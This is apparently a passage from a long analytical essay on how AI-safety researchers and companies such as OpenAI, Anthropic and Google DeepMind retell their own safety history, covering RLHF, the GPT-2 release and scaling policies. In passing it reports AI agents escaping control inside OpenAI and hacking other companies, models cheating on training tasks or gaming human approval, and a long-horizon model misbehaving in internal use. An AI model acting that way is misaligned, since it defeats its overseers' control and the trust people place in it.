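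This is a good objection to Christiano's framework, because being right about how people will build a machine doesn't settle how to make it safe. But showing that agent foundations could help is much easier than showing that it will, and here Ngo relies on the history of science. He asks whether anyone before Newton or Darwin would have expected physics or life to have such a simple theory. He argues that a subject can look messy just because nobody understands it yet. His examples are all fields where a simple theory turned up. Ngo concedes that this hasn't happened in every field, and the examples don't show whether it will happen for intelligence.

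Some of the doubts come from people sympathetic to agent foundations. One early contributor to the field, whose work underlies one of the results Ngo admires, commented that it is extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy but doesn't have much connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are building now. The comment carries some weight because its author had good reason to want the work to matter.

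Another commenter saw a tension between Ngo's history and his recommendation. A deep theory of intelligence would presumably help people build more capable AI, which is Ngo's objection to RLHF. Ngo replied that he had some intuitions about why agent foundations would favour alignment, but that the gap was deep and he still needed to bridge it. Until he does, his history gives more reason to distrust the AI companies than to pursue any particular kind of research.

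Readers could see the recommendation as self-serving, since Ngo works on agent foundations. He also writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that an organisation called Resolution offered him a senior post in the field, then withdrew the offer because his political opinions might put off other recruits. Before the offer, he talked to three people, including Geoffrey Irving, whose work he criticizes in the second instalment.

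Ngo's earlier writing shows that he believed in the importance of insight well before he had a career reason to, but that the prominence he gives agent foundations is newer. In 2022, while working at OpenAI, he argued on LessWrong that hard scientific problems usually require a compelling insight, and that few alignment proposals contained one. A reader noted approvingly that this led him towards agent foundations against his apparent inclinations, so he didn't seem to be fitting the principle to a conclusion he already held. But his introductory course that year offered agent foundations only as an option near the end.

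Ngo also admits in his history that he had strongly downvoted an old post critical of the community's attitude to OpenAI. He discovered this on rereading the post, and now thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating the company. An author who was only promoting himself could have left this out, though such admissions also make readers trust the rest of the account.

Much of what Ngo recommends concerns how people should act rather than what they should research. He wants them to act as if they were choosing on behalf of many others, to state publicly which beliefs their plans depend on, and to say so when those beliefs turn out wrong. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI, answered that restraint earns almost no credit. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to work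 through problems. It published none of them and later had trouble keeping staff and finding money. Such restraint is also a problem for Ngo as a historian, since an account based on papers and products will miss most of what people decided not to build.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano published his retrospective on RLHF in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and was running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that did theoretical work, so his income no longer depended on RLHF. His reputation was still tied to the method, however, because many readers blamed it for the sudden boom in AI.

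He argued first that RLHF was close to the simplest plausible way to align a model, since developers just train it to do more of what people rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't evaluate actions they don't understand, and a model might behave well only until it had a chance to do harm. But the more ambitious methods he favoured also had to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 many researchers thought even RLHF was impractical, so in his view someone had to show that it worked before anyone could improve on it.

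This is sensible engineering, but whether it worked as a plan depends on what came next, and Ngo replies that almost nothing did. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither got far. Christiano might say that the first step wasn't a mistake just because a company failed to take the next one. But by 2023 he could see that the first step had produced a very popular product.

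Christiano denied that RLHF had contributed much to that. He argued that models that imitate good examples work nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He assumes the larger model was trained to imitate good examples, but it was the original GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't test Christiano's claim. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, added that InstructGPT was probably fitted too closely to the people who rated it. Ngo's other example is the early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says was trained without RLHF and behaved wildly. This is suggestive, but Sydney is only one chatbot and differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

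Christiano also thought that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Researchers had trained agents on human feedback before he did, which supports him. Ngo answers that these other people were mostly alignment researchers too, at DeepMind and Anthropic, and that they made the same excuse. This weakens the excuse a good deal, because people who each justify the work by saying the others would do it anyway could in principle agree to wait.

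Christiano's last argument concerned overhang. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. ChatGPT did alert people, including governments, to AI's progress, but it also attracted many billions of dollars in investment. His argument holds only if the first effect matters more than the second, and he estimated neither.

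He was careful not to defend all work called RLHF. He wrote that progress on RLHF was not automatically progress on alignment, and that alignment researchers should work on real alignment problems. Ngo gives him some credit for writing the retrospective but finds it defensive. Irving has come closest to a middle position. Explaining his move to the UK's AI Security Institute, he wrote that the arguments for doing safety work inside AI companies were correct in many cases, but that he had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

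Christiano and Ngo agree on most of the events but disagree about what would have happened without those events. No document can settle that directly, but an experiment could settle part of it. A company could train two chatbots from the same model, one with RLHF and the other only on good dialogues, and see which one people kept using.

### What MIRI had said about human values

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued on LessWrong that language models had proved easier to align than MIRI's older writing suggested. MIRI's writers had often stressed how hard it is to state what people value. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. If someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, it may blow up the building and send her body flying clear.

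Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could now distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in written descriptions about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Developers could in principle use those judgements to define a goal for another system. He concluded that part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected, and that its researchers should be more optimistic. He said he was not claiming that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values.

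Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread the argument. They said they had always expected a very capable AI to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was getting it to want the same thing. The complexity of human values mattered, in their view, because a complicated goal is harder to instil than a simple one. Yudkowsky later added a note to the 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a prediction that AI would struggle to understand human values.

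The record supports MIRI on this. Bensinger published a post called "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in 2013. But the reply doesn't fully answer Barnett, who asked whether people could point to a usable description of human values before AI became dangerous. MIRI seems never to have made a clear prediction about that, which is why both sides could find quotations to support their case. Christiano had been more specific. Looking back on his writing from 2014 to 2020, he noted that he had expected AI systems to predict which behaviour people would rate highly long before they were catastrophically risky. GPT-4 is good evidence for his view, and perhaps mild evidence against MIRI's emphasis.

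Other alignment researchers had worried about something closer to Barnett's version. In a 2019 post, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov discussed a household robot that might break things while cleaning because nobody had told it not to. They proposed that it could learn what people cared about from how they had arranged the house. A language model can now answer directly when asked what people care about. But MIRI did not necessarily share every worry in the wider field.

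Both sides cared about a 2007 essay because of its implications for AI risk in 2023. If MIRI had been wrong about values, policymakers had less reason to believe its warnings about superintelligence. If it had been right, they could take no reassurance from a polite chatbot. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Optimism about alignment suits that business, but the company didn't exist when he wrote the post.

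### Vindication claims

A vindication claim supports a person's or school's authority now by arguing that later events proved them right. *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes one in its title. A sceptical commenter replied that, as an outsider, they couldn't name a particular breakthrough in alignment by MIRI in 25 years or by the safety lab Redwood Research in five. They also suspected that Australia's plans for an AI safety institute might have gone ahead without the movement, because the government mostly talked about deepfake pornography and jobs. These objections don't contradict the title, because people can be right about a danger and still do very little about it.

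The claim is more persuasive when it comes from a former opponent. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had doubted the rationalists' focus on AI, writes in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* that events have since made him withdraw his objection. He also says the rationalists were wrong to expect that AI would arrive later than it did and would need many more new ideas, when it mostly needed more computing power and data. The second error matters for present disputes because waiting for deep new concepts looks less attractive if AI has done so well without them. Ngo would reply that alignment, unlike capabilities, has not done well without them.

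A single forecast can be partly right. Ngo recalls that Dario Amodei and Jan Leike foresaw much faster progress than almost anyone else did, but wrongly expected AGI to exist by now. Someone could make them look right or wrong by quoting only one part of that record.

People who issue a warning have an interest in how well it has aged. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that September. It described a summer in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI, got onto the internet and hacked other companies, and it offered readers 1,000 free copies. These incidents support the book's warning that developers can lose control of AI agents. They are much weaker evidence for its main claim, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*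 similarly treats models that cheat on their training tasks as enough for the rationalists' ontology "to claim victory". But Christiano also expected AI to cause trouble by gaming human approval, so the evidence doesn't favour MIRI over him.

Predictions with numbers are easier to assess. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic went back to threats he had described two years earlier. One was that training AI agents by results on long tasks would produce misaligned ones, and he had put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20 to 25%. Another was that a model might become dangerously misaligned just from learning to predict text. He now thought that increasingly unlikely, but he had already thought it unlikely in early 2023, so he couldn't count it as a pleasant surprise. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is more hopeful about the same period, arguing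 that some old worries don't apply to language models and that the work may be 10 to 20% done. By person-years of work, it places AI safety somewhere between making steam engines safe and the Apollo programme.

### The "pre-paradigmatic" label

Alignment researchers often describe their field as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, a mature science has a paradigm, an achievement that its members accept as a model for further work. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools dispute the fundamentals, and each author has to start more or less from scratch, as writers on light did before Newton. Kuhn developed the idea after spending a year among social scientists, whose open disagreements about what counted as a proper problem or method surprised him.

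The term "pre-paradigmatic" describes AI safety reasonably well, but people also use it to argue for what the field should do. If a field has no paradigm, established experts have less of an advantage and unusual ideas deserve more funding. In 2021, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, told people who wanted to follow his example that the field was pre-paradigmatic and that they would need to find their own way of framing its problems.

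*Science advances one funeral at a time* makes the related argument that incentives reward incremental work when alignment desperately needs breakthroughs. It predicts that the most important ideas will come from people who question what everyone else takes for granted. Readers with "a crazy hunch" can apply to work on it with the post's authors. The title is a popular version of a remark by Max Planck, and a footnote gives his actual words.

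It is unclear whether a field without a paradigm needs unusual ideas more than data. A supporter of agent foundations can argue that alignment lacks the right concepts, while someone running experiments on language models can argue that it lacks the facts needed to form them. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests asking whether an approach is likely to lead to better paradigms as well as whether it is useful. But the post acknowledges that people may not answer accurately, and one commenter began by asking what "paradigm" meant. Kuhn wrote in 1970 that he had no therapy to offer for turning a proto-science into a science.

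The label "pre-paradigmatic" may also be out of date. If the prosaic approach has become standard, as Morgan S thinks, the field already has something like a paradigm, and people who still use the label in 2026 are refusing to recognise it. Ngo mostly avoids this problem by writing of a "failed paradigm", acknowledging that his opponents have one.

### Histories that attack the mainstream

Ngo's history attacks the dominant kind of alignment research and several of its most respected people. He has concluded that the phrase "alignment research" is too corrupted to rally people any more. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he told an earlier critic that the critic had been much closer to the truth than Ngo had, but that both should have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research.

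Ngo's history still fits the claim that practitioner histories confer legitimacy, because Graham and colleagues understood legitimation to cover challengers as well as the people in charge. Under Collini's narrower version of the claim, Ngo's history supports agent foundations and independent researchers against the work that AI companies call alignment. Christiano's retrospective defends his decision to develop RLHF against the objections of people who wished he hadn't.

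Including challengers makes the legitimation thesis more accurate but harder to test. Histories that praise the mainstream and histories that condemn it both fit the thesis, so the direction of the argument isn't evidence for or against it. A better test would be how an author responds when the history conflicts with the research programme. Ngo will have to face this in a later instalment, when he explains why a successful theory of agents wouldn't speed up AI as RLHF did. If he admits he can't, his history will have undermined his own recommendation, which the legitimation thesis would not predict.

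## How AI companies tell their own safety history

When an AI company changes a safety policy, it usually has to explain what the old policy was for, and in doing so it recounts part of its own history. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such explanations. The best-documented example concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. OpenAI has since described its reasons for doing so several times, and Miles Brundage, who helped make the decision, says the company's 2025 description is wrong.

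### Who speaks in a company post

Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, published a personal retrospective on GPT-2 in 2024. Simon Willison quoted it at length on his weblog. Clark had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but in the extracts in *GPT2, Five Years On* he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, since nobody can be sure whether they will happen or how bad they will be. He also thought governments rarely give back power once they have it, though he still wanted people in and around governments to track what AI systems can do. Readers can compare these views with what Clark said in 2019 and hold him accountable.

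OpenAI's posts about the same decision use "we". In the original announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), "we" meant seven named people, including Clark, Brundage, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) describes what "we" used to believe but names no author, so readers can't tell whose memory the description relies on. At least five of the seven had left OpenAI by then, three of them to start Anthropic.

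Companies also write for people who can affect their business. OpenAI ended both its first and last GPT-2 announcements in 2019 by saying it was hiring, and it wrote its 2024 account for an American government agency. Investors read such posts too. A company that admits it dropped a good safeguard to save money may see the admission cited in a lawsuit, whereas an individual who admits a mistake mostly risks embarrassment. Companies therefore have good reason to say they changed a policy because they learned something.

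A lab's safety warning can look self-serving even when it is sincere. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly warn about the risks of its own work without seeming to claim credit for a breakthrough. Many researchers took OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 that way.

### What OpenAI said in 2019

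OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a few lines of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it was not releasing this version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version instead.

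OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right. It expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as biologists and security researchers already did, and wanted to start that discussion. It didn't mention AGI or a sudden jump in what AI could do.

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it said it would discuss its release strategy again in six months but gave no release schedule. The term "staged release" first appeared in May, in an update to the same page, when OpenAI published a somewhat larger version. A larger one followed in August and the full model in November. Shevlane writes that the February policy had initially looked like a partial release, and MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". *Release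 Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report that Brundage co-wrote, also treated February as the start of the staged release. Within nine months an improvised decision had come to look planned, a mild case of rewriting history in which Brundage had a part.

In August OpenAI reported research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. In November it reported that its software could detect about 95% of the text generated by the full model, a rate it considered too low to rely on detection alone. A research centre on terrorism had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

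Outsiders disagreed at the time about how OpenAI handled the release of GPT-2. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reported that many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and damaging academic openness. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

### The 2025 version and Brundage's objection

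In a March 2025 post, OpenAI defended iterative deployment, its policy of releasing AI systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards as it goes. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a "discontinuous moment", but now expected it to arrive gradually, through a series of increasingly useful systems. On the older view, developers could prepare only by practising, which meant treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now held that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

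Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI before leaving. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that he praised most of the post but objected to its history. He wrote that the release of GPT-2 "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said that "none of" the caution had rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He also thought the post treated safety concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

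The table sets OpenAI's successive descriptions beside what it was arguing for each time.

| Date | How OpenAI described the GPT-2 decision | What it was arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | An experiment in withholding a model that people might misuse | A debate on what AI researchers should publish |
| May 2019 | Part of a "staged release" | Time to study each version before releasing the next |
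| November 2019 | The completion of its "original staged release plan" | Staged release as a test case for other developers |
| March 2024 | An experiment that gave it the confidence to release the full model | Flexible rules that allow both open and closed releases |
| March 2025 | "Outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly | Iterative deployment |

The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point. OpenAI and Brundage agree that the company feared misuse, but only the 2025 post connects that fear to a theory about AGI. Some people at OpenAI may have thought of GPT-2 in those terms and left that out of the announcement. Brundage can speak only for himself and the discussions he joined, and he has a reason to defend his own decision.

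Shevlane's interviews suggest that the 2025 post was partly right. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that the company withheld GPT-2 partly because people might misuse it and partly as "a symbolic thing". Cameron reasoned that AI was progressing fast, and that researchers needed to start changing their publication habits while doing so still seemed like a joke, or they wouldn't be ready in five years, when it would be very important. OpenAI was therefore practising on a weak system to prepare for stronger ones, much as it said in 2025. But Cameron expected years of rapid progress, not a single leap, and practising makes at least as much sense if progress is gradual. Shevlane finished the interviews in 2021, so Cameron was not taking sides in the later dispute.

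Brundage also exaggerated a little. "100% consistent" fairly describes OpenAI's conduct from May 2019 onwards, but in February the company had withheld the full model without promising ever to release it.

The best evidence against the 2025 version is OpenAI's own submission to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration a year earlier. OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had released GPT-2 in stages, seen no significant misuse and then published the whole model. It also praised iterative deployment, citing its experience with both products and published models. OpenAI thus presented GPT-2 in 2024 as an early success of the approach it still followed, and in 2025 as an example of an approach it had abandoned, although no new evidence about 2019 had emerged in between.

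However, OpenAI's argument had changed. In 2024 it was asking a government for flexibility and had reason to appear to judge each release sensibly. In 2025 it was arguing that regular releases make AI safer, and a past habit of excessive caution made a useful contrast. By the test applied earlier to Edwin Boring's history of psychology, this is good evidence that the 2025 version served a present purpose. It is much weaker evidence that anyone intended to mislead, because different employees may have written the two documents without comparing them.

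OpenAI may have corrected the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quoted it as saying that the company "didn't release the model", but OpenAI's post now reads "initially didn't release". The extra word makes the sentence more accurate and a little closer to Brundage's account.

Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof is harder to defend, because OpenAI wrote in the same post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might limit some future systems to trusted users. OpenAI also did not say outright that the fears of 2019 had been groundless, although Fortune summarised it that way. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, was more moderate in his criticism. He told Fortune he had the impression that OpenAI was justifying future actions that might not meet its past safety standards.

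The phrase "outsized caution" also relies on hindsight. OpenAI knew in 2025 that GPT-2 had done little harm, but nobody knew that in February 2019. As thezvi argued, the reason to release a model gradually is to find out whether the fears are justified while the developer can still withdraw it.

OpenAI's accounts all leave out a motive that Cameron described to Shevlane, which was to frame the public discussion before Google released similar work. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a post about a related technique and listed the generation of long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. People at OpenAI expected Google to release its work in the usual way. Moving quickly made sense if they cared about publication norms, and it also suited a company competing with Google for attention.

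OpenAI's more recent practice fits Brundage's idea of iterative deployment better than the contrast the company drew in 2025 does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time and had misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Here holding a model back was part of iterative deployment, as Brundage says it was in 2019. A critic could instead conclude that OpenAI's tests were not good enough for it to start using the model when it did.

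### Anthropic's founding and its promises

Anthropic's account of its founding is mostly an argument for having a company like Anthropic. In its 2023 statement of its core views, the company describes its founders' work on scaling laws and argues that some dangers may appear only in the most advanced models, so safety researchers need access to them. A company that builds such models, as Anthropic does, can provide that access.

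The same statement describes an episode similar to that of GPT-2. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company released Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and other available systems had narrowed. Anthropic presents this as restraint, and the company probably did give up an early lead. But the restraint ended within months of ChatGPT's release, so the episode also shows how much a company's caution can depend on its competitors.

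An early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), made the related historical claim that capable language models were now available, so researchers could study alignment on them directly instead of reasoning about hypothetical systems. This was true, and it was a real change for alignment researchers, who had previously had little to experiment on. But the models were available partly because Anthropic's founders had built them. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark had all signed the GPT-2 announcement, and several founders had also worked on its successor, GPT-3.

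Scientific papers seldom discuss their authors' careers, so the omission is not suspicious in itself, but it does affect the argument. Studying capable models is obviously sensible when their existence is taken as given, but if safety researchers helped to create them, a reader may also ask, as Ngo does, whether that was wise.

Anthropic's promises are easier to check than its motives. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the development of more capable models to stricter safeguards. Anthropic said this would require it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it described the new version as more flexible and reported on its first year under the old one. It admitted, for example, that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and judged that its lapses had posed minimal risk. Admissions like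 this are useful to readers, but Anthropic risks little by making them.

The February 2026 revision was far more important, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained the change partly by reviewing what the policy had achieved. It said the policy had pushed it to develop better safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks, but that governments had been slow to act. It also argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace of development.

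The original policy did have the purpose this explanation gives it, since Anthropic had hoped from the start to influence other companies and governments. Its weakness is that many readers in 2023 took the pause as a promise about Anthropic's own conduct, whatever other companies or governments did, and a promise to stop matters most when competitors continue. Anthropic had already qualified the promise, and the 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The 2026 change was therefore less sudden than it looked, but it still removed the part of the policy that would have burdened Anthropic most.

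### Google DeepMind and the pledge on weapons

Google adopted a set of AI principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. They applied to DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014. In February 2025 Google removed the list.

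Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a joint post. They recalled that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology becoming as widespread as mobile phones. They also pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

The argument that democracies should lead in AI explains why a company would withdraw a promise about weapons, because someone who holds that view may also want companies to help democracies' armed forces. The spread of AI since 2018 doesn't explain it. If anything, a promise of restraint matters more once a technology is powerful and widely used. Hassabis and Manyika could have made the argument about democracies without any history. A history of the pledge itself would have had to mention the employees' protest, and so the possibility that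 Google had made the promise to calm its staff.

### When a reinterpretation becomes a misdescription

Institutions should be free to say what they have learned. By 2025 OpenAI had six more years of experience with language models than when it withheld GPT-2. If a company could never call an old precaution unnecessary, it would have to keep every precaution it took, and would probably take fewer in the first place. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how governments would respond to its policy. Individuals also reinterpret their pasts, and Ngo's reassessment of his time at OpenAI is one of the more convincing parts of his history.

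Later experience can show how a decision turned out, but not why people made it, which depends on what they knew and wanted at the time. OpenAI was better placed in 2025 than in 2019 to judge that GPT-2 had proved fairly harmless. But the claim that it withheld GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly needs evidence from 2019. A company misdescribes its past when it gives its current view as the reason for an old decision, or replaces the reasons it gave at the time with others that it can't document.

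By this standard, OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 misdescribes only the motive. It correctly reports the fear of misuse and the practice of treating a weak model cautiously. Anthropic's account of its scaling policy is a reinterpretation, because the company announced the change and readers can compare the versions. Whether Anthropic was right to abandon the commitment is a separate question. Hassabis and Manyika did not clearly say why Google had adopted its pledge, so their post is better described as incomplete.

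OpenAI could have argued for iterative deployment without the disputed history. It could have written that it withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse, that little misuse followed, and that it now believes it learns more from releasing models than from withholding them. Brundage might still have disagreed with the policy, but he would have had much less reason to accuse the company of rewriting its history.

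## Insider books and the journalists who rely on insiders

Unlike many company posts, books have a named author, but the author may not have witnessed the events described. Stuart Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took part in the dispute they write about, while Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby are journalists who rely on people who worked at the AI companies. Publishers sometimes obscure this difference. Penguin Random House advertises Hao as a "longtime AI insider", although she has covered OpenAI only as a reporter.

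### Two books by participants

Russell starts *Human Compatible* (2019) with how he came to worry about AI. Soon after moving to Berkeley, he read a David Lodge novel in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. It struck him that AI researchers had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. The textbook he published with Peter Norvig in 1995 ended with a section on that question, which reached no firm conclusion. By 2010, he writes, many people had begun to wonder whether superhuman AI would be a good thing, but most were outsiders. By 2013 he thought that the question might be the most important one facing humanity and that it belonged in mainstream research.

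Readers can check part of this story, because the 1995 textbook still exists. The story also helps Russell's argument, because AI specialists will find it harder to dismiss someone who wrote their textbook than a lifelong futurist. Judea Pearl, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in his endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book had converted him, and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists".

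In his chapter on the AI debate, Russell mostly uses historical examples to answer particular opponents. He adapted the chapter into a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had attributed fear of AI to ignorance. Russell replied that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates had all raised concerns. He claims less for these forerunners than he would by naming them as founders, since he only has to show that well-informed people worried.

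Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg had also complained that people who talk about AI's risks ignore its benefits. Russell answered with the history of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries decided to abandon nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. High costs also slowed reactor construction, so the accidents explain only part of the decline. But the example suits readers who build AI, because it presents safety work as protecting their industry.

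Russell is less careful about his opponents' motives. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, had said that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell suspects that its authors were uniting to defend AI against perceived attacks, but he offers no evidence of this. He concludes that researchers must replace AI's "standard model", in which a machine pursues a fixed objective. In Russell's alternative, the machine is uncertain about its true objective and therefore defers to people. This is his own research programme, so his history, like Boring's, ends with a recommendation that he had an interest in making.

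Yudkowsky and Soares open *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a one-sentence letter that hundreds of AI scientists signed in 2023, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The authors name two of the most distinguished signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then say that they signed it too, though they considered it "a severe understatement". Readers learn that eminent scientists are worried before they meet two authors who are far more worried. The letter is good evidence that the concern had become respectable, but it doesn't support the book's title, because a scientist could sign it while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

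Russell had reason to be wary of reporters. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal 2020), a review of his book, retells his story of a World Economic Forum meeting where he guessed, strictly off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. A newspaper article appeared less than two hours later. Journalists have also spread stories he wanted spread. TIME's *Stuart Russell* begins with his joke that humanity received an email announcing the arrival of superior aliens and sent back an out-of-office reply.

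### What Hao and Mallaby had to work with

Hao visited OpenAI's offices in 2019 and wrote the first major profile of the company. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI*, Deck's (2025) review of *Empire of AI* (2025) for The Nation. The company later invited her to interview employees at its headquarters but withdrew the invitation. She interviewed more than 90 current and former executives and employees anyway, and used internal memos and Slack messages. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* reports over 300 interviews in total, with around 260 people.

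Hao argues that OpenAI resembles a colonial empire because it uses talk of benefiting humanity to justify taking labour, data and natural resources from poorer countries. She supports this with reporting from outside the company. In Kenya, she met a man who had earned less than $13 a day reading violent and sexual text to help train OpenAI's filters. Deck finds the argument compelling but notes that episodes of corporate intrigue often overshadow it. He also thinks Hao says little about Google and Meta, which pursued growth on a similar scale before OpenAI did.

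Mallaby had the access that Hao lacked. He spent more than thirty hours talking to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow. He also interviewed more than a hundred other people. His book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), portrays Hassabis as a scientist who understands the dangers of AI but may be unable to contain them.

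*The Infinity Machine*, an extract from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine, describes his frequent meetings with Hassabis above a London pub. Hassabis explained there that he had been slow to see the promise of language models because he had thought a machine couldn't understand the world from words alone, without acting in it. People tend to tidy up old mistakes when asked about them, but Mallaby could compare this explanation with DeepMind's original business plan, which had called the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" mistaken.

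The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, a mostly favourable review, says Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy". In its view, his portrait of Sam Altman is less nuanced, and he had already decided against Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who fell out with Hassabis. It also criticises him for largely ignoring the workers who shape how models behave, some of whom Hao went to Kenya to find. Neither review is by a historian. Deck reports on AI and journalism, and The Wire's lead reviewer is an economist.

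### Why OpenAI scaled up its language models

Both books describe how people at OpenAI who were concerned about safety came to favour larger language models. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces long passages of Hao's account. Dario Amodei wanted to extend RLHF from toy environments to language, but GPT-1 was too limited. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

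OpenAI had just warned that people might misuse models like GPT-2, and a larger one could be more dangerous. Amodei argued that this was a further reason for the company to build one as fast as possible but not release it immediately, which would increase its lead. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

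Hao also reports motives unrelated to safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Some researchers hoped a stronger model would win over Bill Gates, who was sceptical of Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI. They showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019, which reduced his resistance enough for the deal to go through.

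In the passages that Richard Ngo quotes, Mallaby gives a simpler reason. Geoffrey Irving told him that the researchers had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Mallaby calls the result "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". He attributes the aggressive scaling to Amodei, Irving and Paul Christiano, though Christiano denies supporting it for GPT-2.

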